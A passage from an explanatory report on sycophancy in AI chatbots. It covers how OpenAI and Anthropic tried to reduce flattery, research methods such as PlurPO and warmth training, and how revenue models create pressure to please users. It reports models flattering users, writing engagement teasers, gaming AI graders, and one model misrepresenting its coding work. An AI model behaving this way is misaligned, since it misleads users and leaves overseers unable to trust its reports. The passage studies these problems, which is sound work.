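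OpenAI also said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. This is the best published indication of remaining demand for the model, but it understates GPT-4o's popularity among those who could use it. Free users could use only GPT-5.2, according to the PCMag article reposted in APH Networks' *OpenAI Kills GPT-4o, the Model That Praised Everyone to a Fault*. If one user in 20 paid, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those with access. The figure also does not measure how many people would have chosen GPT-4o over the original GPT-5, because by January OpenAI had already made the alternative warmer.

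The users who remained were attached to GPT-4o. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune that they protested against the retirement partly because they found the newer model cold, even after OpenAI had spent several months trying to make ChatGPT friendlier. OpenAI had yielded to complaints in August, in the first days of an important launch, but it held firm in February, when it could see that few people still used the model. This is what one would expect if usage decided the matter, as Altman had said it would. Worries about GPT-4o's safety may also have contributed, but OpenAI did not give them as a reason in its announcement.

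### From GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI kept adjusting ChatGPT's manner in 2026. The table summarises the changes to its everyday "Instant" models that the company describes in its release notes.

| Date | Model | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 22 January | GPT-5.2 | More conversational, better at adapting its tone |
| 10 February | GPT-5.2 | More measured and grounded |
| 3 March | GPT-5.3 | Fewer dead ends, caveats and overly declarative phrases |
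| 16 March | GPT-5.3 | Fewer teasers, such as "You'll never believe…" |
| 28 May | GPT-5.5 | More natural, fewer overly long answers |

The February and March changes show that following user feedback does not always make a model warmer. GPT-5.2 could be "cringe" and overbearing, and it made unwarranted assumptions about people's emotions, according to 9to5Mac's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.3 Instant update to make ChatGPT less ‘cringe’*. OpenAI said that GPT-5.3 "directly reflects user feedback" on tone and conversational flow. OpenAI also reduced teasers, which promise a surprise in the next message and are an obvious way to prolong a conversation. It has not explained how the model came to write them.

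None of these entries refers to sycophancy, and a change in a model's tone is weak evidence of how readily it agrees with users. OpenAI did address agreement in August 2026, when it revised the Model Spec to clarify how its models should respond to false or unsupported premises, which would include the candle-maker's subscriber figure. Some users insisted that ChatGPT was as sycophantic as ever. A journalist who informally tried five ways to make it flatter and agree reached a different conclusion in TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’*, but one person's five attempts cannot settle the question.

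When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, users complained about problems other than sycophancy. Early testers found that it got stuck in unproductive loops, stopped before finishing tasks and gave confusing answers, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026). OpenAI replied that some reviewers had missed last-minute improvements, but agreed that the experience could be better. Its developer guide describes Astra as more concise by default, according to *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* (Southern, 2026).

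The nine benchmarks that OpenAI charted at the launch measure skills such as science, coding and professional work, and none tests for flattery. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, found that most feedback was negative. He thinks Astra can solve extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what its user wants, and that it is very good at producing whatever an AI grader will rate highly. If he is right, OpenAI's training may have replaced some of the pressure to please users with pressure to score well with AI graders, which can also reward the wrong things.

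Altman conceded at the launch that OpenAI needed to do more to make its models "nice to work with", and said it would prioritize this in upcoming releases. The phrase could mean following instructions better or having a more pleasant manner, and Altman did not say how the company would measure it.

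## Making models less sycophantic

A company can reduce flattery by telling its chatbot not to flatter in the system prompt. This is quick and cheap, but it does less than training, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o in April 2025. Developers therefore also change how they score a model's answers during training, or which examples it learns from.

### A penalty for flattery

The most direct method is to score each practice answer for sycophancy and subtract that score from the reward:

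new reward = old reward − λ × sycophancy score.

The weight λ sets how much the penalty counts. OpenAI trained GPT-5 in roughly this way, according to the model's system card, a report on safety tests published with the model. The company took conversations typical of ChatGPT's use, scored the model's answers for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward signal.

A small penalty for sycophancy can be enough to make a model favor the honest answer. In the earlier example, with approval weighted at 60% and quality at 40%, the flattering answer to the candle-maker earned a reward of 0.71 and the honest one 0.68. After strong training, the model gave the honest answer about 5% of the time. If a grader scores the flattering answer 0.9 for sycophancy and the honest one 0.1, a λ of 0.1 lowers the rewards to 0.62 and 0.67. With these rewards, the same training produces the honest answer more than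 99% of the time.

A heavy penalty can make the chatbot harsh. The honest answer might have scored 0.1 for sycophancy instead of zero because it began with a kind word about her candles. A curt version of the same warning might score zero but please users less, with an old reward of 0.65. Once λ exceeds 0.3, the curt version beats the kind one, although it is no more accurate. The method therefore needs a grader that distinguishes kindness from flattery, and Isley and colleagues found that common measures of sycophancy often fail to separate the two.

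### Corrected preference data

A company can also keep the reward formula and correct the comparisons that the reward model learns from. Staff might recheck the comparisons that an agreeable answer won and reverse the undeserved wins. If praise for the candle plan won 60 of 100 comparisons, reversing ten would produce a tie. Reversing 20 would put the warning ahead 60–40, and a model trained with β at 0.1 would then give the warning about 98% of the time.

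This works best for questions of fact, because someone has to know which answer is better. As Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out, most published methods for reducing factual sycophancy train on correct answers, but a quarrel between two sisters has no correct answer to train on. They trained models with access to human verdicts on such disputes, but this did not reduce the models' tendency to side with the user.

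Preference data may also be only part of the cause. In a study of how models revise answers, Shapira and colleagues told models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader checking facts would. The user's false belief shifted the answers about as much in both cases. If models agreed only to please the user, they should have agreed less when the user could not see the answer. Models also deferred more often to experts, reference works and lookup tools than to users. Some factual sycophancy therefore seems to come from a general tendency to accept claims in the prompt. Models could still have learned this tendency from human ratings, so the experiment doesn't rule the ratings out as a cause.

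### Practising disagreement

Another approach is to find the situations in which a model gives in to users and train it on them. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes how the company did this. It randomly sampled one million conversations from March and April 2026 and filtered them for unique users, which left about 639,000. An automated classifier then picked out 37,657 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives.

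Another classifier graded Claude's replies for sycophancy, based on whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit and spoke frankly regardless of what the person wanted to hear. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of conversations overall, but in 38% of those about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships. Anthropic concentrated on relationships because they were a far more common topic than spirituality and accounted for about a third of all sycophantic conversations.

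In conversations about relationships, Claude often agreed outright that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only one side. It also helped people read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness. Users pushed back in 21% of these conversations, compared with an average of 15% in other areas. Across all topics, Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. Pushback may not explain the whole difference, since people probably argue more about subjects where it is already hard to stay neutral.

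Anthropic used these patterns to write artificial conversations about relationships. In some, the user criticises Claude's first assessment or gives a lot of one-sided detail. Claude wrote two answers to each, and a separate copy of Claude graded how well they followed its constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave. In a similar exercise, the candle-maker might reply that all her friends love the plan and that Claude is being negative. The better answer would acknowledge her disappointment and still say that nothing supports the subscriber figure.

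Grading against written principles has an advantage over a single penalty for sycophancy, because the principles can also rule out coldness and lecturing. OpenAI also uses its Model Spec in training, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes teaching the model to understand the Spec through a large and varied set of examples. The weakness of Anthropic's version is that the grader is another copy of the model, so if Claude tends to accept a one-sided story, the grader may do the same.

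Anthropic tested the new models on real conversations that users had shared through the feedback button, in which earlier versions of Claude had been sycophantic. It gave each new model the first part of a conversation as though the model had written Claude's side itself. This is a hard test because Claude tends to stay consistent with what it has already said. In relationship conversations, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6. Opus 4.7 and another new model, Mythos Preview, also improved across personal guidance as a whole.

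In one of these conversations, a person asked whether their text messages were anxious and clingy. The older Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer when the person objected. Opus 4.7 replied that the messages weren't clingy but that the person had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation.

Anthropic changed many things between these models and did not train a comparison model without the new conversations, so it does not claim that those conversations caused the improvement. The test may also favour the newer models, because Anthropic chose test conversations in which older models had failed. A new model that was just as sycophantic, but in different conversations, would score better on this test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the grading, and staff checked only a small number of its decisions by hand.

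### Asking who else would object

A chatbot often sides with whichever person in a quarrel is asking. In October 2026, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues proposed Pluralistic Preference Optimization (PlurPO), a method that makes the model consider the other people involved. It uses only the model's own judgements.

If the candle-maker wrote that she wanted to put the savings she shares with her partner into the business without telling him, PlurPO would turn her message into training data as follows.

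1. A frozen copy of the model lists people other than the user whom the advice could affect, and keeps the three most relevant. Her partner would be one of them.
2. The model in training writes ten answers. Some respond to her message as written, some take the viewpoint of one of the affected people, and some respond to a retelling of the situation by someone else. This variety matters because a model that endorses users by default might otherwise produce ten endorsements.
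3. The frozen copy labels each answer as endorsing her or pushing back. It then plays each of the three people, and the candle-maker herself, and decides whether each would accept or veto the answer.
4. The method pairs answers that everyone accepts with answers that at least one person vetoes, and labels the accepted ones as better.
5. Training makes the accepted answers more likely and the vetoed ones less likely.
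6. The updated model writes new answers, and the process repeats. The main experiment used three rounds.

The researchers chose vetoes over a majority vote so that several people with little at stake could not outvote the one who would be hurt.

For each pair, training minimises

−log σ(β × [log(π(a)/π₀(a)) − log(π(v)/π₀(v))]) − (α/|a|) × log π(a).

Here, a is the accepted answer, v is the vetoed one, and |a| is the length of the accepted answer. The model in training gives an answer probability π, and the starting model gave it π₀. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The first term falls as the model favours the accepted answer over the vetoed one more strongly than the starting model did. But it would also fall if both answers became less likely, as long as the vetoed one dropped faster. The second term, weighted by α, prevents this by rewarding the model for keeping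 the accepted answer likely.

The table shows the main results for four small open models. Human verdicts come from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly.

| What the model does | Ideal | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorses a user's plan to do something harmful | 0% | 34.4% | 3.4% |
| Clears a user whom human readers judged to be in the wrong | 0% | 75.0% | 34.1% |
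| Clears both people when each tells their side of one conflict | 0% | 62.9% | 26.6% |
| Differs from humans in how often it endorses users asking for general advice | 0 points | 17.8 points | 8.0 points |

Readers had judged some of the users to be in the wrong, and after training, the models still told about a third of those users that they weren't. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained a separate version for each of the four kinds of prompt and tested it on new prompts of the same kind, so the table doesn't show that a single model would improve on all four. An AI model judged the answers.

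The rates for harmful plans and general advice exclude answers that take no clear position. On harmful plans, training with PlurPO raised the share of cases in which Qwen3-8B explicitly endorsed or criticised the user's plan from 16% to 86%.

The researchers also trained a version of the same model to be neutral, and it took a position in fewer than 1% of cases. When a user wrote that they had cheated on their girlfriend, the neutral model told them their feelings were valid and did not address the cheating, while the PlurPO model called the cheating a betrayal of trust. Neutrality can therefore come across as approval, which matches the earlier finding that readers often take neutral replies that way.

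The training data that PlurPO produced with an 8-billion-parameter model also reduced sycophancy in a 32-billion-parameter model. Reusing the data saves computation, since the method requires many simulated judgements for every prompt. PlurPO probably helps most when the user's plan would hurt someone else. If the candle-maker risks only her own salary, other people have less reason to veto the praise.

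Judging any of these methods requires a reliable test. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) examined SycEval, which tests whether models give way to rebuttals, and found that moving the instruction about answer format changed how often they did. Such details can determine which of two models looks more sycophantic. A developer could therefore lower a model's sycophancy score without making the model more honest.

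### What training for warmth does

Companies also train chatbots to be friendly, and this can increase the sycophancy they are trying to remove. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested this on five models, including GPT-4o and two versions of Llama. They took 3,667 chatbot answers from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite them in a warmer style without changing their meaning or facts. They then fine-tuned each model on the rewritten answers and compared it with the original on questions with verifiable answers.

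| Subject of the questions | Rise in error rate after warmth training |
|---|---|
| Medicine | 8.6 points |
| Common falsehoods | 8.4 points |
| Conspiracy theories and disinformation | 5.4 points |
| General knowledge | 4.9 points |

The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, depending on the task. Across all models and tasks, warmth training raised the chance of a wrong answer by an estimated 7.4 percentage points. The gap between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user said they were sad, 11 when the user stated a false belief, and 12.1 when the user expressed both a false belief and an emotion. The abstract gives a range of 10–30 points, which is higher than most of these averages.

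Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways unrelated to warmth, so the researchers ran several checks. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest Llama model lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. The warm models wrote shorter answers, but adjusting for length reduced the estimated effect only from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

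In the most informative check, the researchers trained three of the five models on the same conversations, but with the answers rewritten in a cold style that was direct, concise and unemotional. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower, so fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the warm models' errors. However, the two styles may differ in more than warmth, since the cold answers were also meant to be concise.

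Ibrahim and colleagues also tried asking for warmth in the system prompt instead of training models on warm answers. Accuracy often fell here too, but the drops were smaller and less consistent. A company that wants a friendlier tone may therefore take a smaller risk by changing the prompt than by retraining the model.

### Whether warmth and candour can be separated

An answer can be both warm and candid. Isley and colleagues' considerate rewrites of critical comments almost always kept the original verdict. Opus 4.7's reply about the text messages was also kind without giving in.

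It is hard to train a model to be warm without making it more agreeable. Ibrahim and colleagues trained models on answers rewritten to sound warmer. The rewritten answers kept their facts, yet the models trained on them made more factual errors. The researchers suggest that models may have picked up a link between warmth and evasion from human writing, because people often soften hard truths and tell white lies to protect a relationship. Human raters may also have rewarded warmth over correctness.

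But the study's definition of warmth included validating language as well as empathy and informality. The models were therefore trained partly to validate users, so the result is weaker evidence about the effect of kindness alone. The researchers propose rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of warm disagreement, such as a skilled therapist's replies. They tested neither idea and consider it an open question whether either would preserve both qualities.

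A company that makes its chatbot warmer should at least test it again with users who are sad or mistaken. Standard tests of knowledge and mathematics would have missed most of the damage here. OpenAI's announcement of a warmer GPT-5.1 would have been more informative with such a test.

### What companies report in system cards

The GPT-5 system card of August 2025 gives baseline figures for sycophancy. On a fixed set of prompts likely to elicit it, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, where lower is better, while GPT-5's quick model scored 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040. In early A/B tests on real conversations, sycophantic answers were less common from the quick model than from GPT-4o, by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. Both measurements showed an improvement, though OpenAI designed them itself.

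OpenAI's September 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra has sections on jailbreaks, health, factual errors, deception and disobeying restrictions, but no heading in the safety or alignment chapters mentions sycophancy. Some of the tests cover related behaviour. In long conversations with simulated users, Astra followed OpenAI's policy on emotional reliance more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol also misrepresented its coding work four times as often as Astra at the highest reasoning setting. Neither result shows how Astra would respond to the candle-maker's figure of 2,000 subscribers, because a chatbot can discourage dependence and report its own work truthfully but still overpraise a plan.

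Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, also from September, describes results on safeguards, including tests of user well-being, as mixed compared with the previous model. In its study of personal guidance, Anthropic says it has begun to track in its system cards how well Claude follows its principles on honesty and preserving users' autonomy. These principles cover more than sycophancy, since a chatbot can be frank and still make people's decisions for them. When Google launched Gemini 3 in November 2025, it said the model was less sycophantic but gave no figure in the announcement.

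Each company designs its own tests and can change them between models. System cards can therefore show a company's progress while it keeps the same test, but readers cannot use them to rank companies.

### A comparison of 102 models

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies, including versions of GPT-5.6, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. The messages covered the 30 decisions from their experiment, with two messages per decision from users leaning opposite ways. Another AI model counted how many points in each first reply supported the user's leaning and how many opposed it.

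Testing both leanings matters because one side of a decision may have better arguments. A model that gave everyone the same arguments would support the user about half the time on average, whichever side was stronger. All 102 models gave more supporting than opposing points, so they were adapting their arguments to the user. Nearly three quarters of them were less sycophantic than the baseline chatbot in the main experiment, and all were less so than the deliberately sycophantic one.

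The researchers found no significant trend since 2024. They estimated a fall of 0.24 percentage points a year, but the data are also consistent with a yearly rise or fall of roughly 1.5 points. If companies had been making their models steadily more flattering to win users, this measure should have risen. But the comparison counts every model equally, regardless of how many people use it.

It also covers only first replies, so it cannot detect a model that starts with balanced advice and then gives in when the user objects. Every model received the same system prompt, but companies write their own and may add memory of the user. The messages concerned decisions such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger, while Anthropic found the highest rates of sycophancy in conversations about spirituality and relationships. About 27% of replies contained no points on either side,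 and the researchers counted these as evenly balanced.

The flat trend is therefore compatible with the improvements OpenAI and Anthropic report. A model might stop praising weak plans and hold its position under pressure, but still open with three reasons in favour and two against.

### Too much disagreement

A chatbot can also err by resisting users who are right, such as a candle-maker with a signed order from a hotel chain. Many tests wouldn't detect this. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), which applies SycEval to models at different stages of training, focuses on how often they abandon a correct answer under pressure. SycEval calls this "regressive" sycophancy, and calls a change from a wrong answer to a right one "progressive". A model that never changed its answers would score perfectly on the first measure, and only the second would reveal its failure to correct wrong answers.

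Shapira and colleagues tested simple remedies for sycophancy. They used system prompts that warned models against deferring to users and, in open models, adjusted internal activations linked to sycophancy. These changes made models less likely to adopt a user's suggestion, but also less likely to adopt one from an expert, a textbook or a tool. The two declines were closely correlated, at 0.87 for the leading commercial models and 0.90 for the open ones.

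The researchers then identified a tiny set of weights that supported sycophancy in open models and set them to zero. This greatly reduced sycophancy and left the models' other abilities largely intact, but it weakened their response to corrections from reliable sources. The two behaviours seem to depend on some of the same weights, so a developer may struggle to remove one without affecting the other.

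A better test would compare how often a model accepts a bare assertion with how often it accepts a credible source. By this test, Claude Opus 5 was less sycophantic than Claude Sonnet 5 but also less responsive to good evidence. A credible source raised Opus's acceptance rate by only 6 percentage points, compared with 20 for Sonnet. However, half of the suggestions were wrong, so a model whose own answers were already correct had some reason to keep them.

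A chatbot that disagrees too much when giving personal advice criticises people who did nothing wrong. PlurPO made this error more common on the Reddit posts, but it still matched the human verdicts better overall than the alternatives did. On paired accounts of the same conflict, it blamed both people about as often as it cleared both. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report both kinds of error for this reason. A developer that reports only a fall in sycophancy might have achieved it by making the chatbot blame more people.

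### The cost in ratings and retention

None of these studies measures whether a less sycophantic model loses users. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues collected no new data from people. Ibrahim and colleagues asked people to rate how warm the answers seemed, but did not study whether those people came back. Anthropic analysed transcripts and proposes interviewing people later about what they did with the advice. Its users can rate replies with a thumbs up or down, so Anthropic could check whether franker answers receive lower ratings. The study does not report that comparison.

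OpenAI came closest to measuring how much reducing sycophancy lowers users' ratings and return rates, because it estimated GPT-5's sycophancy from conversations in A/B tests. But it did not report how either changed in those tests.

Experiments offer only indirect evidence of how users would respond to a franker chatbot. People in the three-week study found a neutral chatbot less helpful than a sycophantic one, which suggests that more candour could lower ratings in conversations about personal choices. Conlon and Schwardmann did not test a less sycophantic version of their chatbot. There is still no published estimate of how many users, if any, a company would lose by making its chatbot franker.

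## Revenue models, growth targets and public promises

A company's revenue model partly determines how much it would mind losing users who want flattery. Companies that rely on subscriptions, usage-based pricing, advertising or social platforms all benefit from keeping customers, but the value of an extra hour of conversation varies widely among them.

### What each revenue model rewards

A subscriber pays the same whether she sends five messages a month or 500, while every message costs the company computing power. In a simple model,

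profit per subscriber = (monthly price − monthly cost of serving her) / share of subscribers who cancel each month.

Suppose a company charges $20 a month for a chatbot, spends $8 a month serving each subscriber, and loses 5% of its subscribers each month. The average subscriber is then worth $240 over the life of her subscription. If a more flattering chatbot cut cancellations to 4%, she would be worth $300. But if she also chatted more and the cost of serving her rose to $10.40 a month, the gain would disappear. The company therefore profits from flattery that stops people from cancelling, but usually not from flattery that only makes conversations longer. It can still profit from longer conversations if a customer chats so much that she buys a more expensive plan.

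Consumers can cancel at any time, and Rolfes (2026), in *Anthropic*, an analyst's note for the research firm PitchBook, describes their loyalty to AI products as behavioural rather than contractual. A subscription company therefore has as much reason to watch return visits as one that sells ads. The monthly bill prompts some people to ask whether the chatbot is worth $20, and their answer is closer to a considered preference than the choice to send one more message. But the candle-maker might still decide to pay because she believes the chatbot's praise.

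Business customers often pay by the token, a short fragment of text. Anthropic charges $20 per million tokens that its Opus 5.5 model writes, according to Sacra's investment research profile, *Anthropic*. A 1,000-token answer costs the customer two cents, and padding it to 1,500 tokens would earn Anthropic another cent. Cordle objects in *Token Bloat, Valuation Trap* that Anthropic can bill for every needless word.

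Customers limit that incentive by watching their bills. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) cites a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consulting firm Bain, in which 40% reported that AI had cut their costs by less than 10%. A customer who finds Claude wordy can move the work to a cheaper model. Flattery is also of little use in much of this work, partly because the manager who pays the bill is often not the person being flattered. The incentive is stronger if the customer runs a companionship or advice app built on Claude, because flattery that kept users talking would earn money for both the customer and Anthropic.

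Without advertising, a company hopes to recover the cost of a free user's messages if the user later subscribes. Ad revenue can cover that cost directly, so the company can benefit from a longer conversation even if the user never subscribes.

The revenue from a long conversation depends on how advertisers pay. When OpenAI put ads in ChatGPT in February 2026, it charged $60 for every 1,000 times an ad appeared. Within ten weeks the price had fallen as low as $25 in some cases, and OpenAI moved to charging per click, with bids of $3 to $5, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT ads just went cost-per-click*. At $4 a click, 1,000 ad appearances must lead to 15 clicks to earn the original $60, or about six to earn $25.

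Charging advertisers per click weakens the incentive simply to keep users chatting, because someone who spends an evening describing a quarrel with her sister may see many ads and click none. It strengthens the incentive to encourage conversations that end in a purchase, which could also favour flattery. If ChatGPT praises a candle-maker's business plan, she may click on an ad for wax and jars, but if it tells her to try a market stall first, she may put off buying them. Training ChatGPT to encourage such clicks would break OpenAI's rule that ads do not influence answers, and there is no evidence that the company does it.

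A social media company can profit from a free chatbot with no ads, because someone who opens Instagram to talk to an AI character may stay to look at other things. Of the four revenue models, this one gives a company the most direct reason to value the time users spend for its own sake.

### From income to a training decision

Revenue affects how a chatbot behaves only if the company makes it a training goal or a test for release. The table lists the public evidence that companies have done this.

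| Revenue model | Income grows when | Evidence of a link to training or release |
|---|---|---|
| Subscriptions | Customers join and don't cancel | OpenAI compared daily return rates when choosing its April 2025 update |
| Usage-priced sales | Customers send and receive more text | None so far |
| Chatbot advertising | People see or click more ads | None so far |
| Social platforms | People spend more time in the apps | Meta trained its AI characters for engagement |

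ChatGPT had no ads in April 2025, but OpenAI still had a reason to value return visits. This is the best evidence that charging users is not enough for a company to avoid the pressure towards flattery. No public account shows that anyone at OpenAI estimated how many subscriptions the update's higher return rate would bring. The company may have valued return visits as a sign of quality, as a source of future income, or both. Nie and colleagues likewise reported how much people used Meta's characters, but not how much money Meta made from that use.

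Revenue can also influence training by shaping how a company allocates staff and computing power. If programmers bring in most of the money, the company has good reason to work hardest on code. It might then neglect how its chatbot answers someone with a failing marriage, but neglecting those answers is a different problem from rewarding flattery. Anthropic did work on personal guidance, although such conversations made up only about 6% of its sample.

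### Growth targets and missed goals

OpenAI missed its target of one billion weekly ChatGPT users by the end of 2025. It then missed several monthly sales targets in early 2026, after Anthropic had gained ground among programmers and businesses. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026), which summarises the Wall Street Journal's reporting, adds that subscriber losses remained a challenge.

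*A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), published by OpenAI, reports that ChatGPT had passed a billion weekly users by 31 August 2026. In December, OpenAI put the figure at 1.2 billion, of whom 100 million, or about one in 12, were subscribers, according to *OpenAI冲刺IPO* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网. If OpenAI persuaded 1% of the others to buy its cheapest plan at the US price of $8 a month, it would earn about $1.1 billion more a year. In August, its ads were earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year. Turning free users into subscribers therefore gives OpenAI at least as strong a commercial reason to please them as showing them ads does.

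OpenAI's plans for advertising are much larger than its results so far. The Next Web reports projections of $2.5 billion in ad revenue for 2026, $11 billion for 2027 and $100 billion for 2030. If the ads had earned at August's rate from launch through December, they would have brought in less than $0.9 billion in 2026. OpenAI can close the gap by finding more advertisers and opening new markets, as it has been doing, or by showing people more ads. Only showing more ads depends directly on how much people use ChatGPT.

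Revenue has also fallen short more recently. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At the end of November its annualised revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, was $50 billion, about the same as two months earlier and 20% below the company's target. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) relays the Journal's explanation that the disappointing debut of GPT-6.2 was largely to blame. OpenAI released that model only in November, so it cannot account for the whole two months. But if the explanation is even partly right, OpenAI's most recent commercial trouble came from a model that users found confusing and unreliable, not from one that flattered them too little.

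Anthropic's revenue in the same quarter was considerably higher, at $17 billion. This was up 47% from the second quarter, when revenue had grown 144%. The company made an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that the company mainly blamed expensive short-term computing contracts, and that price cuts and discounts had reduced revenue by about $600 million. Making Claude more flattering would not fix the computing costs or the revenue lost to lower prices.

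Most of Anthropic's money comes from businesses. Usage-priced sales made up 79% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra, and about 11,900 large customers supplied 74% of revenue over the previous year. Subscriptions, some bought by businesses for their staff, made up the other 21%. That is still $6.9 billion, more than Anthropic's total revenue in 2025, so the company has a growing financial interest in whether individual users come back.

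Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors in October 2026 that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts with Muse, the company's personal agent, in a month and a half, according to the broadcaster CNA. That figure shows that people were curious about Muse, but it doesn't measure how many kept using it.

### When revenue replaces users as the main target

On 3 December 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told staff that weekly users would no longer be the company's most important measure. *OpenAI Tells Staff Revenue Is Its New 'North Star' as IPO Nears* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the memo: "Our most important business metric will be top-line revenue." Brockman wants staff to consider how each project will affect revenue before they start it. He described weekly users as a proxy, one step away from income. According to 凤凰网, a person familiar with OpenAI's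 plans said the company still intends to increase the number of weekly users.

The change could reduce the pressure towards flattery. A free user who returns every day for compliments raises the count of weekly users but may never pay, while a business that saves money with ChatGPT may spend a great deal on it. EMARKETER's *Anthropic files to go public, testing investor appetite for enterprise AI* predicted that investors' enthusiasm for Anthropic might lead other AI companies to favour business tools over consumer engagement. Anthropic has since raised $81 billion in its stock market listing, and OpenAI expects to list its shares in 2027.

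The memo could also increase the pressure. OpenAI now measures itself by "time-discounted revenue", which gives less weight to income further in the future. Brockman also wrote that most projects should aim at a shorter period, such as six months. Suppose an update makes ChatGPT more flattering and brings in an extra $10 million a month for half a year. Users then lose trust in ChatGPT, which costs the company $10 million a month for the following year. The update looks like a $60 million gain over six months, but over 18 months it is a net loss of $60 million. Discounting future income by 10% a year reduces that loss only to about $50 million, so the six-month horizon matters far more than the discounting.

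Brockman made exceptions for some long-term investments, including AI for drug development and work to keep OpenAI's general reasoning models at the frontier. He also told staff to resist pressures "which get in the way of the mission". The memo is too recent to have affected any released model, and the published extracts do not mention user signals, tone or sycophancy. Like Altman's code red memo a year earlier, it shows what executives wanted staff to achieve but very little about how engineers would train the next chatbot.

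### The dispute over advertising

OpenAI argues that ads let people use a better chatbot without paying for it. In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), Fidji Simo, who then ran its applications business, said ads would give users of the free and $8 plans more access with fewer limits. The most expensive plans carry no ads. Altman has said that Anthropic "serves an expensive product to rich people", while OpenAI has to reach billions who cannot afford subscriptions.

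OpenAI also keeps ads apart from answers. Labeled ads appear below the answer, and advertisers receive only totals, such as views and clicks. OpenAI matches ads to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and their responses to earlier ads, according to its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). It doesn't show ads to people it believes are under 18, or near sensitive topics such as health, mental health and politics. Free users can turn ads off if they accept fewer messages a day.

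Anthropic rejected ads in February 2026, a few days before OpenAI's went live. Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* gives the example of someone who has trouble sleeping. An assistant without ads would explore causes such as stress or a noisy bedroom, while one with ads might also look for a chance to sell something. OpenAI's current rules would probably keep ads out of that conversation because it concerns health, but they don't clearly keep ads out of one about a quarrel or a business plan.

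Anthropic's second argument against ads bears more directly on sycophancy. The company says that even ads in a separate part of the window would create an incentive to increase how long people spend with Claude and how often they return, though the most useful conversation may be a short one. Keeping advertisers away from the answers does not address this objection, because the pressure would come from the company's own wish for more use.

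Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI on the day the ads launched, shares this worry about engagement. She warned in the New York Times that OpenAI risked following "the same path as Facebook". She also worried about privacy, because choosing ads requires OpenAI to analyse what people confide in ChatGPT. The two companies are also linked through Simo, who, Digiday notes, led the launch of advertising in Facebook's news feed and later ran the Facebook app.

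Anthropic gains commercially from this argument. It makes most of its money from businesses, so it gives up much less by refusing ads than OpenAI would. It also advertised the refusal in Super Bowl commercials that attacked ads in chatbots. The Next Web credits the campaign with an 11% rise in Claude's daily active users, though commercials with such a large audience might have brought in new users whatever their message. That commercial interest doesn't make the argument wrong, but Anthropic applies it selectively. It warns that ads would give a company a reason to encourage return visits, but doesn't acknowledge that subscriptions do too. Its claim that "Claude's only incentive is to give a helpful answer" is therefore too strong.

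Some evidence shows how users feel about the ads, but it measures trust in the product rather than the honesty of its answers. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that it had seen "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and that few people dismissed the ads. It did not define those metrics or say whether it had compared people who saw ads with a random group who did not. In an Ipsos survey cited by The Next Web, nearly two-thirds of US adults said that ads in AI search made them trust the results less. Both findings could be true, since people may dislike the idea of ads and still use ChatGPT as before, in which case a company that looked only at their behaviour would miss the objection.

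Testing whether ads make a chatbot more sycophantic would be hard. Researchers could send the same weak business plans to ChatGPT through free and paid accounts and compare the praise. A difference would be a warning sign, but finding none would be weak evidence that ads have no effect. If OpenAI trained one model for everybody and ads had influenced that training, subscribers would receive the same flattery without seeing any ads. A better test would compare successive models as advertising grows, while accounting for other changes between them.

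For now, ads are probably too small a part of OpenAI's income to dominate its decisions. Ad revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion is about 2% of the $50 billion in annualised revenue the company reached in the autumn. If ad revenue came close to the $100 billion projected for 2030, OpenAI would have much more to lose from a change that reduced use. When OpenAI announced its plans for ads, the blogger Manton Reece (2026) wrote that a company that earns money from ads finds it hard not to optimise for more of them.

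### What the companies have promised

OpenAI and Anthropic have both made written commitments that bear on engagement or flattery. Each covers only part of the problem.

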